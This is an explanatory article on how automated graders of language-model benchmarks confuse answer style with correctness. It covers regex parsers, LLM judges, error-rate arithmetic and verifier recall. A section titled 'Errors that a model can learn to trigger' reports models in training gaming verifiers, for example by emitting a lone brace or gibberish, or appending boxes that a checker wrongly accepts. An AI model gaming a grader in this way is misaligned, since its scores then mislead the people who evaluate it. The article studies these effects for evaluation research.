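# Telling style from correctness when AI answers are graded automatically

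## What does an automated grade measure, and where can style enter it?

Researchers, companies and governments learn much of what they know about a language model's abilities from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, most with a reference answer that counts as correct. A model may answer thousands of these questions in one run, so software usually marks the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from a network of government bodies (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), defines an automated evaluation as one in which no person directly judges the correctness of individual answers. The software that judges them is called a grader, and it can be anything from a few lines of text-matching code to a second language model with written marking instructions.

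An automated grader sees only the text of a response. Two responses can give the same numerical answer but differ in length, layout or stated confidence, and some graders will pass one and fail the other. Anyone who sees only the average score will mistake that for a difference in ability. The kind of grader therefore matters a good deal. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% scored responses at least partly by exact matching against a reference answer, 17.1% by using a language model as judge, and 13.0% by human ratings. The sample ends in 2024, so the share using language-model judges is probably higher now.

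### One arithmetic question, from prompt to average

In a small word problem, a shop sells 12 lamps at €15 each and spends €130 on stock. How much money does it have left? The shop takes in €180 and keeps €50, so the reference answer is 50.

The evaluation software first puts the question in a prompt, which often specifies how the response should end. These prompts vary even within one benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Two require a last line in a fixed form, one requires the letter of the chosen option, and one only includes an instruction to think step by step. The effect of such choices can be small. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one recent model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance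 with so few questions.

The model then writes its response, typically some working and a conclusion. Next comes answer extraction, the step of locating the final answer in that text, and for arithmetic a parser (a rule-based program) usually does it. XTuner, an open-source library for training language models, contains a typical one with two settings. "Strict" requires four hash signs followed by the number, the convention of GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems. "Flexible" takes the last number it finds. A cruder rule skips extraction and searches the whole response for the reference answer. Here is how the three rules treat five possible endings, of which the first four are correct:

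| End of the response | Four hash signs, then a number | Last number in the text | "50" anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| #### 50 | right | right | right |
| #### €50 | wrong | right | right |
| The shop has €50 left. | wrong | right | right |
| The shop has €50 left of the €180 it took. | wrong | wrong | right |
| The shop has €150 left. | wrong | wrong | right |

The strict rule fails three correct responses, one of them because of a currency sign. The last-number rule fails the response that adds harmless context. The substring search passes every correct response, but it also passes the incorrect one because 150 contains 50. Length can also affect the grade. For speed, XTuner's parser searches only the last 300 characters, so it misses a correctly formatted answer if the closing remark after it is long enough.

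The software then compares the candidate answer with the reference answer. A plain text comparison treats 50, 50.00 and "fifty" as three different answers. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has more lenient options, which UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes. One compares numbers after stripping currency signs, thousands separators and asterisks, and another tests for mathematical equivalence. But Inspect's ordinary text-matching scorer checks by default whether the response ends with the reference answer, so a correct response fails if an offer to show the steps follows the answer.

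An average score depends on a decision about what counts as an answer. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives a response zero if the parser finds no answer in it, and keeps that zero in the average. If a judge model returns a verdict that the software cannot read, the item is dropped from the average instead. In the policy's example, one item is right, one is wrong, one crashes during scoring and one gets an unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is one half, because only the first two items count. Dropping the other two is defensible, since a grading failure should not count against the model under test. But if that model makes a formatting slip that leaves the parser without an answer, its average falls as much as it would for a wrong answer. Inspect can label format failures, refusals and empty responses separately, so an analyst can tell them apart in the logs, but not from the average.

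### Language models as graders

Parsers suit short answers of a known form. For more open-ended answers, evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's answer. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a template that combines the question, the response, a criterion (often the reference answer) and grading instructions. The judge writes its reasoning, then gives a grade in a set format. This pipeline also ends with a parser, which uses a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to extract the last such grade from the judge's output.

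How style can affect a grade depends on what the grader receives. Once a parser has extracted the final answer, such as 50, it compares only that with the reference answer. A judge model receives the whole response, including any working, headings, apologies and offers of further help, and any of it can affect the verdict. Evaluators try to prevent this by instructing the judge. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, tells the judge to ignore any explanation or linguistic cues in the answer, but whether a judge complies has to be tested.

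A judge that has the reference answer only needs to compare the response with it, but its grades can still vary when the response is untidy. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, reports that current models often reply at more length than the question needs. To show where its grades were inconsistent, the benchmark's judge graded each response ten times at a high-randomness setting. Some of the disagreements were about correctness, as when a response gave an approximately right number, and others were about whether the model had attempted an answer at all. Epoch AI adds that the choice of judge model can noticeably change scores on benchmarks of this type.

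Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out whether the response is correct. That is trivial for the lamp problem, but when a problem is beyond the judge's ability, a confident tone and an orderly layout may be among the few cues left, so style probably affects the grade more.

Evaluators also choose between pointwise grading, where the judge scores one answer alone, and pairwise grading, where it picks the better of two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the two estimate different quantities. Pointwise grading against an answer key aims to measure accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, while pairwise grading gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks a given model. If both models answer 50, a pointwise grader can pass both. A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie must still pick one, and because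 the substance is equal, the answers differ mostly in presentation.

A rubric grader is an LLM judge that scores an answer against a list of written criteria, such as "states the correct profit" or "explains each step clearly". Style can affect the score by design, because "clearly" is a criterion about style. It can also affect scores on criteria that have nothing to do with style. *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, a 2026 study of LLM judges that rate research ideas, varied the presentation of the ideas under controlled conditions and reported the largest effects on the ratings for clarity and feasibility. Presentation arguably should affect a clarity rating, but better prose does not make an idea more feasible.

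That study also measured sensitivity to substance separately from resistance to style. This was sensible, because a judge that gave every idea the same mark would resist style perfectly but couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones.

### What counts as style

In grading, style means the features of a response that can change while its answer stays the same: length, formatting, tone and wording. Substance is the answer given. "It's €50" differs in style from a page of headed, bulleted working that concludes with €50, but it differs in substance from "It's €60". Most cases are this clear, but two kinds are borderline.

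Style can enter a grade through hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "probably" that lower an answer's stated confidence. "Probably €50" still commits to €50. "It could be €50 or €130, I really can't say" commits to neither, so a grader that withholds credit is responding to substance. The grading prompt for SimpleQA, the benchmark that *SimpleQA Verified* revises, makes roughly this distinction. As *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces it, the prompt permits hedging and guessing if the response contains the full reference answer and nothing that is incorrect or contradicts it, so a hedge does not excuse a wrong statement. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* puts "I don't know" in a separate category, "not attempted", but counts even a random guess as an attempt.

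The other border case is formatting that the task required. If the prompt demands four hash signs and the model leaves them out, it has failed to follow an instruction but has not made an arithmetic error. In the code of Oumi, another training library, a comment above the strict search pattern reads "this also tests the formatting of the model". Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed call for structured output formats such as JSON, which models can find hard to produce whatever the task. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for a failure at the task.

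In educational testing, construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct, the attribute a test is meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divides it into irrelevant difficulty, as when heavy reading demands lower poor readers' scores on a test of subject knowledge, and irrelevant easiness, as when stray clues in the questions let people answer correctly without the knowledge. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, gives the example of handwriting, whose quality is irrelevant to judging an essay's content. In automated grading, a parser that rejects "€50" adds irrelevant difficulty, while a judge that rewards length adds irrelevant easiness for models that write long answers.

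What counts as irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure, and Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but a legitimate part of a test of broader mathematical competence. Similarly, missing hash signs are a real defect if another program will read the model's output, though they are still not evidence about its arithmetic. Evaluators therefore need to decide what they are measuring before they can call anything a style effect, and many have not. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that claims about AI capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, often do not match what the benchmark measures.

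### Three reasons a score can fall

Suppose a model that used to pass the lamp question now fails it. The model may still write that the shop has €50 left, but in a form the grader no longer accepts. This is a grading artifact, a difference in scores caused by the grader rather than by the correctness of the answers. Or the model's behaviour may have changed, so that it declines to answer or explains how to do the sum without doing it, although a different prompt would still produce the right number. Or the model may have lost the capability, so that it gets the sum wrong whatever the prompt.

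AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which addresses a well-known dispute about whether GPT-4 had declined, distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour. It stresses that a model may have a capability and not display it in response to a particular prompt, and that the later stages of training can suppress a capability as well as bring it out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise recommends that evaluators experiment with prompts and settings before they draw conclusions, because default settings can hide what a model can do.

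In the first case, every answer is as correct as before. In the second, the written answers are worse or missing, so the grader is right to mark them down, and a user who needs the sum done has a fair complaint. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model can no longer do arithmetic.

Style and correctness can also change together. An instruction to be brief changes the style of a response, and it may also remove the written working that kept the arithmetic correct. If the score then falls, part of the fall may be an artifact and part a real rise in errors. Comparing two prompts is therefore a weak test of the grader. Grading the same answer in two styles is much more informative, since correctness then stays fixed by construction.

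*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on tests of how well people use AI, describes test validation as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to the real domain, and finally to a decision. A grading artifact breaks the first inference, so the error carries into all the later ones.

### How grader errors move an average

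A grader can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong answer that it marks correct, and a false negative is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Write *p* for the true accuracy, *f* for the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and *n* for the share of correct answers that it fails. Of the correct answers, a share 1 − *n* gets through; of the wrong ones, a share *f* does. Adding the two groups gives (1 − *n*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

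$$\text{observed accuracy} = f + (1 - f - n)\,p$$

This is an old result about imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, expressing it in terms of sensitivity (1 − *n*) and specificity (1 − *f*).

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, so *p* = 0.80, and *f* = 0.02. If *n* = 0.01, the grader passes 792 of the 800 correct answers and 4 of the 200 wrong ones, and the score is 79.6%. If the model then starts to write in a style that the grader handles badly, and *n* rises to 0.10, the grader passes 720 correct answers and the same 4 wrong ones. The score falls by 7.2 points to 72.4%, although the answers are as correct as before.

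The size of such a fall depends on the model's true accuracy, *p*. A rise in *n* lowers the score by the increase multiplied by *p*, because only correct answers can become false negatives. The same change of style would lower the score of a model with a true accuracy of 20% by just 1.8 points. False positives raise scores, and they raise those of weak models most. Lee and colleagues show that the two effects balance when true accuracy is *f*/(*f* + *n*); the raw score is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. For a judge with *f* = 0.3 and *n* = 0.1, that level is 75%.

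Grading errors matter less when comparing models, provided both models face the same *f* and *n*. The constant then cancels, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *f* − *n*). With *f* = 0.02 and *n* = 0.10, a true lead of 5 points shows up as 4.4. The smaller gap is harder to detect, but the better model stays ahead as long as the multiplier is above zero.

The condition fails when errors depend on style and the models write differently. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 80% and a style that gives it *n* = 0.10, while model B has a true accuracy of 76% and *n* = 0.01. With *f* = 0.02 for both, A scores 72.4% and B scores 75.7%, so the weaker model leads by more than 3 points. Adding questions would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a related distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of graders that supply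 rewards in training. They call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, it is independent of the question and the response, and systematic if it depends on a property of the response such as its format. They are concerned that a model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors. On a leaderboard, these errors can distort the comparison even if no model has learned to trigger them, because the grader's error rates can differ between models that write differently.

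An evaluator can solve the formula for the true accuracy by subtracting *f* from the observed score and dividing by (1 − *f* − *n*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this correction under its usual name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The evaluator estimates the two error rates from a sample of answers with human labels, and those rates must also hold for the answers under test. In the example above, the correct rates turn 72.4% back into 80%, but the rates from before the change of style turn it into only 72.6%, so nearly the whole artifact remains after the correction.

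Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data when comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers. The multiplier (1 − *f* − *n*) was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Correcting both models with a single shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points. Fiedler did not test why the judges handled the two models so differently, so style is only one candidate explanation, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. Fiedler advises measuring a judge's error rates separately on each model's answers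 before trusting a comparison, and the same reasoning applies to one model that writes in two styles.

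## When does a parser mark a correct answer wrong, and what repairs it?

A parser's mistakes are easier to trace than a judge model's, because each one comes from a line of code that anyone can read. Suppose a bag holds three red balls and three blue ones, and a multiple-choice question asks for the probability of drawing a red one. The options are (A) 1/3, (B) 1/2, (C) 2/3 and (D) 3/4, and the prompt tells the model to finish with "The answer is (X)." A simple regular expression for finding the letter is:

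```
answer is \(?([A-D])\)?(\.|$)
```

It matches the words "answer is", then a letter from A to D with or without brackets, then a full stop or the end of the text. The software keeps the last match, so that a model can correct itself along the way. Here is what it does with five responses that all give the right answer:

| End of the response | Letter extracted | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is (B). | B | right |
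| The probability is `\boxed{B}`. | none | wrong |
| The answer is (B), assuming the balls are well mixed. | none | wrong |
| The answer is (B). A common mistake is to think the answer is (C). | C | wrong |
| The answer is 0.5. | none | wrong |

The boxed answer fails because the phrase "answer is" never appears. (Models often put final answers in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics.) The answer with a caveat fails because it has a comma where the pattern requires a full stop. Dropping that requirement would fix it, but then "The answer is Denver" would count as a choice of D. The fourth response fails because the last match is the option that the model rejected. Taking the first match would fix that, but it would misgrade responses that start with a wrong answer and then correct it. The last response gives a value where the pattern requires a letter,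 so no change to the punctuation will help.

In three of these four failures, the parser returns nothing, so the failure is visible in the logs. In the other, it returns C, which looks like any other wrong answer. The miss rate, the share of responses from which a parser extracts no answer, therefore understates how often the parser fails.

### How often rules fail, and how far rankings move

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared a parser with human readers. Eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU, under four kinds of prompt. Four annotators read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option each one chose, if any. The parser used 18 patterns, which the researchers had tuned on sampled answers. They also tested xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to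 extract answers. The table gives the agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and here has a maximum of 100:

| Prompt | 18 patterns | xFinder (8B version) | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

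People could read the free-form responses almost as reliably as the formatted ones, but the parser's patterns were noticeably less reliable on the free-form ones. Patterns not tuned for these models would probably do worse.

Requiring a fixed answer format can remove parser errors, but it can also make models get more questions wrong. With xFinder as the extractor, the models scored 1.7 points higher on average when the prompt left the format open, and 2.5 points higher on science and mathematics questions. On those questions, they scored higher without the format rule even when the 18 patterns were used for scoring and missed more answers.

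Models also differ in how well they keep to a format. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, ran 13 open models on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and logged which extraction rule found each answer. The main rule looks for the "answer is" phrase that the prompt requests. It found an answer in more than 95% of outputs for ten models and 92% for an eleventh, but only 84% and 73% for two small DeepSeek models. They inspected the outputs manually and attributed the lower rates mainly to formatting faults such as missing spaces. If an evaluator had used only that rule and marked all other outputs wrong, the last model could not have scored above 73%, even if all its answers were correct.

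Whether parsing errors change a ranking depends on how close the models' scores are and how badly the rule suits them. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction methods to five open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a strict rule ranked them 8B, 32B, 14B. A rule that recognised more phrasings ranked them 14B, 32B, 8B, and one that looked for a bracketed letter near the end ranked them 8B, 14B, 32B. The three models' best scores under any rule were only 1.7 points apart, so small shifts were enough to reorder them.

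On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the shifts were much larger. With the flexible rule built into a popular evaluation library, an 8B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.1% and Qwen3-32B scored 33.3%. With a rule adapted to mathematical notation, they scored 83.4% and 89.6%, so the 8B model went from 52 points ahead to 6 points behind. With the library's strict rule, no model scored above 3.3%.

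An evaluator who sees a score of 3.3% on school arithmetic will suspect the parser, but a shift of a few points is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary difference between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the work on the Tülu 3 models found that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### Ordered fallback rules

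A common repair is a list of rules that the software tries in order, from strict to loose. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, built one after analysing more than 5,000 responses to basic arithmetic tasks. Their parser looks first for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "The answer is", then in code blocks and formatted text, and finally applies rules specific to the task. They report a success rate of 98.7%. The parser also checks that the extracted text is a solution and not a repeat of the input, because a response to a sorting task, for example, may well quote the unsorted list before or after the sorted one.

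Nowak and colleagues' list differs slightly because their prompt asks for the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter. The software looks for the main phrase, then for "Answer:", then for the text of any option, and finally takes the last sentence of the response. A small model then picks the option closest in meaning to the extracted text. The software could read almost every response, but for the DeepSeek model with the most formatting faults, it had to fall back on the last sentence in 17% of responses.

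Those frequencies show how often each rule fired, not how often it was right. Looser rules extract answers from more responses, but they also make more mistakes. In the standard code for MMLU-Pro, as Nowak and colleagues reproduce it, a late rule takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, which can be the pronoun "I". If the earlier rules find nothing and the response ends with "I hope this helps", the parser records option I, so the grade depends on a polite closing remark that is purely a matter of style.

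Jo and colleagues found similar misreadings. Their rule for single capital letters once extracted a "C" that was a unit of measurement in the text of an option. Rules that search for the "correct" answer also fail on questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, because the model may call several statements correct while working through them. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit which found that a fallback chain for mathematics accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, probably because the chain's tolerance was proportional to the number.

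Fallback rules are easy to add and still worth having. But it makes sense to log which rule found each answer and check a sample from each rule by hand, since most misreadings will come from the last rules tried.

### Comparing mathematical answers by value

An answer can be extracted perfectly and still be marked wrong, as when the response gives 0.5 and the reference is 1/2. Mathematical verifiers handle such cases by converting both answers into expressions and testing whether they are equal. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers. The simplest, from the training library verl, mostly compares strings, while those from the Qwen team and Hugging Face can interpret LaTeX. The test set had 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer, and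 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

On responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, about 99% or more of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers also rejected some correct answers. Recall, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, averaged 86% for the string-based verifier and 92% to 93% for the other two. On the hardest of the four datasets, it ranged from 78% to 88%. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, it fell to between 35% and 58%.

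A parser can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form from the reference. In one case, the reference was the symbol for "*n* choose 4", and the model wrote the equivalent fraction *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. In another, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. More notation rules might fix the first case. Fixing the second also requires checking the question, because π/4 equals 45° only when the quantity is an angle.

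Recall fell as the answering models got stronger. The Hugging Face verifier's recall averaged 92% on two long-reasoning DeepSeek models, well below its recall on weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, and the rules handle those answers worst. This makes progress look smaller than it is. If true accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while the false-negative rate rises from 2% to 8%, the score rises only from 68.6% to 73.6%.

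Checkers do much worse on collections of awkward problems than on typical benchmarks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on three models' answers to 250 mathematics problems that earlier researchers had selected as difficult or hard to verify. The checkers recognised 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers, and none accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong ones. The spread shows how much the results depend on the choice of checker.

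A parser's settings also affect whether it accepts a correct answer. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise, four configurations of common verifiers graded the same rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, and two configurations of a single library gave different verdicts on half. An evaluation report should therefore give the library's version and settings as well as its name.

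Huang and colleagues propose a hybrid that applies the rules first and has a language model recheck only the answers they reject. This keeps the rules' precision on the answers they accept and limits the model's mistakes to the rest. On the hardest dataset, adding a small model trained for verification raised recall from 88% to 98%, while precision fell from 99% to 98%. When Tao and colleagues used the same small model alone on their difficult problems, it accepted only half of the correct answers and 6.3% of the wrong ones. The best rule-based checker did better on both measures.

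### A second model that extracts the answer

A language model can also replace the extraction rules. Unlike a judge, an extraction model only has to find the answer in the response, and ordinary code then compares that answer with the reference. On free-form responses, xFinder agreed with the human readers about 5 points more than the 18 patterns did (see the table of agreement scores). When the answer came after step-by-step reasoning, xFinder's agreement was still 7 points below the agreement between annotators.

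Most of the parser's disagreements with the annotators were over responses that the annotators thought gave no valid answer. Some of these responses contradicted themselves, such as one whose reasoning led to Europe but whose conclusion was "B. Africa". Others endorsed several options. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 test cases of each kind, and the larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of those with several answers. How much this matters is debatable, because an examiner could reasonably take the stated conclusion as the answer. If that conclusion is wrong, the response scores zero either way, so the score changes only when the extracted option is correct.

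A more worrying error is that xFinder, which receives the question and the options along with the response, sometimes seems to answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that did not settle on any option. The 8-billion-parameter version assigned one anyway in 6% to 68% of cases, depending on the wording and the benchmark, and its choices were right 68% to 90% of the time, far above chance. A 500-million-parameter version assigned options even more often under one wording, but on MMLU-Redux its choices were about as accurate as random guesses. So a capable extraction model can raise the tested model's score by answering questions that the tested model did not, and a weak one adds noise to the score.

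### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues propose answer regeneration. The evaluator sends the original question and the full response back to the model, adds the prefix "Answer:", and turns off reasoning mode. For multiple-choice questions, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters after the prefix, so no parsing is needed. For open questions, the model writes a short answer that simple rules can read.

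On MMLU, this raised every model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for that model. It also put the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign that the earlier order was an artifact. That is weak evidence, because larger models are not always better. Srivastava and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B on basic arithmetic, 86.5% to 84.1%, though the larger model had a lower instruction-following score there, so format may have played a part. A manual check of 300 disagreements on MMLU is better evidence, because the restated answer matched human readers' interpretation of the response far more often.

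Regeneration did not always score higher. On GSM8K, a well-adapted rule scored 91.9% for Qwen3-8B and regeneration scored 91.1%. Jo and colleagues checked GSM8K cases where the two methods disagreed and found that regeneration was right in only 16.3% and the rule in 6.1%, so neither method was right in most of these cases.

Restating can also change the answer. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the new answer sometimes differs from one given explicitly in the original response. When the length limit cut off the reasoning, as happened in 3% to 7% of MMLU responses, the model may produce an answer that the original response never reached. They count this as an advantage, but it changes the test slightly because the model gets a second attempt after reaching the limit.

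The choice of model for the second step can also affect the score. When Jo and colleagues used other models to restate the answers, very small ones often gave similar scores. But the weakest of the five reasoning models scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 71% to 73% when the 8B, 14B or 32B Qwen3 model restated them. Part of that increase may come from those models' own knowledge, as with xFinder. Jo and colleagues recommend that the tested model restate its own answers, which requires one extra call per question.

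### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Parsers and verifiers also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, so training reinforces whatever they accept. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using either rules alone or a hybrid verifier. The trained model averaged 57.3 over six benchmarks when the hybrid verifier used an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model as its second stage, and 55.0 with rules alone.

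They then fine-tuned that second-stage model to be a better verifier. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but about 450 steps into training another model with it, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model in training had learned to produce a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The best checkpoint from that run averaged only 55.6.

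Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of trick answer. One kind fooled a small mathematics model in 77.9% of cases and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37.8%. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict were the most vulnerable. xVerify, which gives a verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% of trick answers in any of six representative categories, and training against it showed no sign of gaming. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers may therefore still be unreliable in training.

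Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, following a study by Egashira and colleagues, and this distinction helps explain such results. A change in a model's writing can avoid or trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model in training can produce its trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

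In the studies reviewed, random grading errors mostly slow learning. One model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct, although another model collapsed with 30% reversed. Exploitable errors can do far more damage. In one controlled experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

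When someone tests a finished model, it is not being trained to exploit flaws in the grader, so the success rates of these attacks overstate the errors on ordinary answers. But a model can keep habits from earlier training. Gupta and Joshi cite models that learned to append a box to get past the Hugging Face verifier, and models that switched to Chinese because a checker rejected answers in English. A parser could therefore favour a model trained with a similar parser.

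The four failures in the table of ball-drawing answers are all systematic, so rerunning the test on a model with the same habits would reproduce them. Sampling several answers per question may not help much. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though part of this may reflect the difficulty of the question.

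### Unparsed answers: wrong, excluded or guessed

Whatever the repair, some responses will remain unread, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The parser reads 800 responses, of which 640 are right, and finds no answer in the other 200. There are three usual choices:

| Treatment of the 200 unread responses | Calculation | Score |
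|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Exclude them | 640 / 800 | 80% |
| Pick an option at random | (640 + 50) / 1,000 | 69% on average |

If the parser read the 800 correctly, the true accuracy is between 64% and 84%, depending on how many of the unread responses were right.

In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) treat the first figure, 64%, as a measure of usable performance under a format rule. To estimate accuracy regardless of format, they divide it by the share of responses that follow the format. The result here is 64% / 0.8 = 80%, the same as excluding the unread responses. They show that the estimate approaches the true accuracy as format-following approaches 100%. Below 100%, the estimate relies on the assumption that the unread answers are right about as often as the others.

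Jo and colleagues looked separately at responses whose reasoning had not finished within the length limit. For Qwen3-32B, the best parsing rule found a correct answer in 37% of these, an incorrect one in 32% and none in 31%. Of the responses it could read, 54% were correct, compared with 82% over the whole test. Excluding the unreadable responses would remove mostly hard questions and inflate the model's score. Each model would also be graded on a different set of questions.

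Excluding answers the parser could not read does not remove the effect of the format itself. Do and colleagues asked a 2024 version of ChatGPT to mark its final answer in seven different ways, such as in bold or in double brackets. After they corrected for unread answers, its accuracy on MMLU still varied across the seven formats with a standard deviation of about 15 points (a variance of 235). Newer models probably vary less.

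Guessing when the parser finds no answer is the hardest repair to defend. Do and colleagues call default answers incorrect practice, because the default may not be what the model actually answered. Random guessing also means that a model that returns nothing would score about 25% on a four-option test and 10% on a ten-option one. Standard MMLU-Pro evaluation picks a random option as its last resort. Nowak and colleagues did the same, but they had a longer list of rules and needed the random choice only once.

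If another program will use the answers, it makes sense to mark an answer wrong when the parser can't read it. If the aim is to measure knowledge, it is better to read those answers by another method and publish the parser's miss rate alongside the score. Truncated responses and refusals need separate counts, because a better parser cannot recover an answer from either.

### Publishing a strict score and a tolerant one

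MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* shows how an evaluator can do this. MedVision is a benchmark in which models measure and locate structures in medical images. Its published scores count an answer only if it stands between two specified tags. A second pipeline sends every response to another language model, Gemma 4 31B, which looks for the answer wherever the tested model wrote it. Each task then gets two reports, a strict one and a tolerant one, calculated with the same code. Results for 18 models were:

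| Task | Responses | Readable, strict rule | Readable, after the second pass | Highest rejection rate for one model, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% | 85% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% | 40.0% |

The percentages that MedVision calls success rates count readable answers, not accurate measurements, since the strict rates are exactly the share of answers left after rejections. For Llama 3.2 11B, the rate on the tumour task rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its apparent failures to answer were failures of format. The two reports assess the accuracy of the recovered measurements separately, using measures of error.

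The main fault of extraction models is that they may supply an answer of their own, and the pipeline has safeguards against this. Gemma receives neither the image nor the reference answer, and it must quote the sentence in which it found the answer. Ordinary code then finds that quotation in the response and takes the digits from it, so a number that the tested model never wrote cannot enter the results. Gemma could still pick the wrong number, such as an intermediate value, but its answer is used only when the strict rule found none. To check the extraction, Gemma also processes the responses that the strict rule could read, and the report gives the rate of agreement on them.

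Each response gets one of four labels: answer in the expected format, answer in another format, no answer stated, or undetermined. The last label covers the roughly 0.4% of responses that neither the strict rule nor Gemma could process. MedVision notes that a low rate after the second pass may still mean that a model reached the length limit, so evaluators should check that limit before they blame the model's ability. It also warns that Gemma's output varies between runs on identical hardware, even with random sampling off, and advises evaluators to release the saved extractions instead of expecting others to reproduce them.

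## Do AI judges favour long or formatted answers when correctness is the same?

Researchers test whether padding, headings and bullet points affect a judge model's verdict by changing one feature of an answer, keeping its content fixed, and counting how often the verdict changes. In the simplest test, the judge compares an answer with a longer or more heavily formatted copy of the same answer. The judge should call a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each copy about equally often.

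A signed bias score summarises the result. For length, it is

$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter answer})$$

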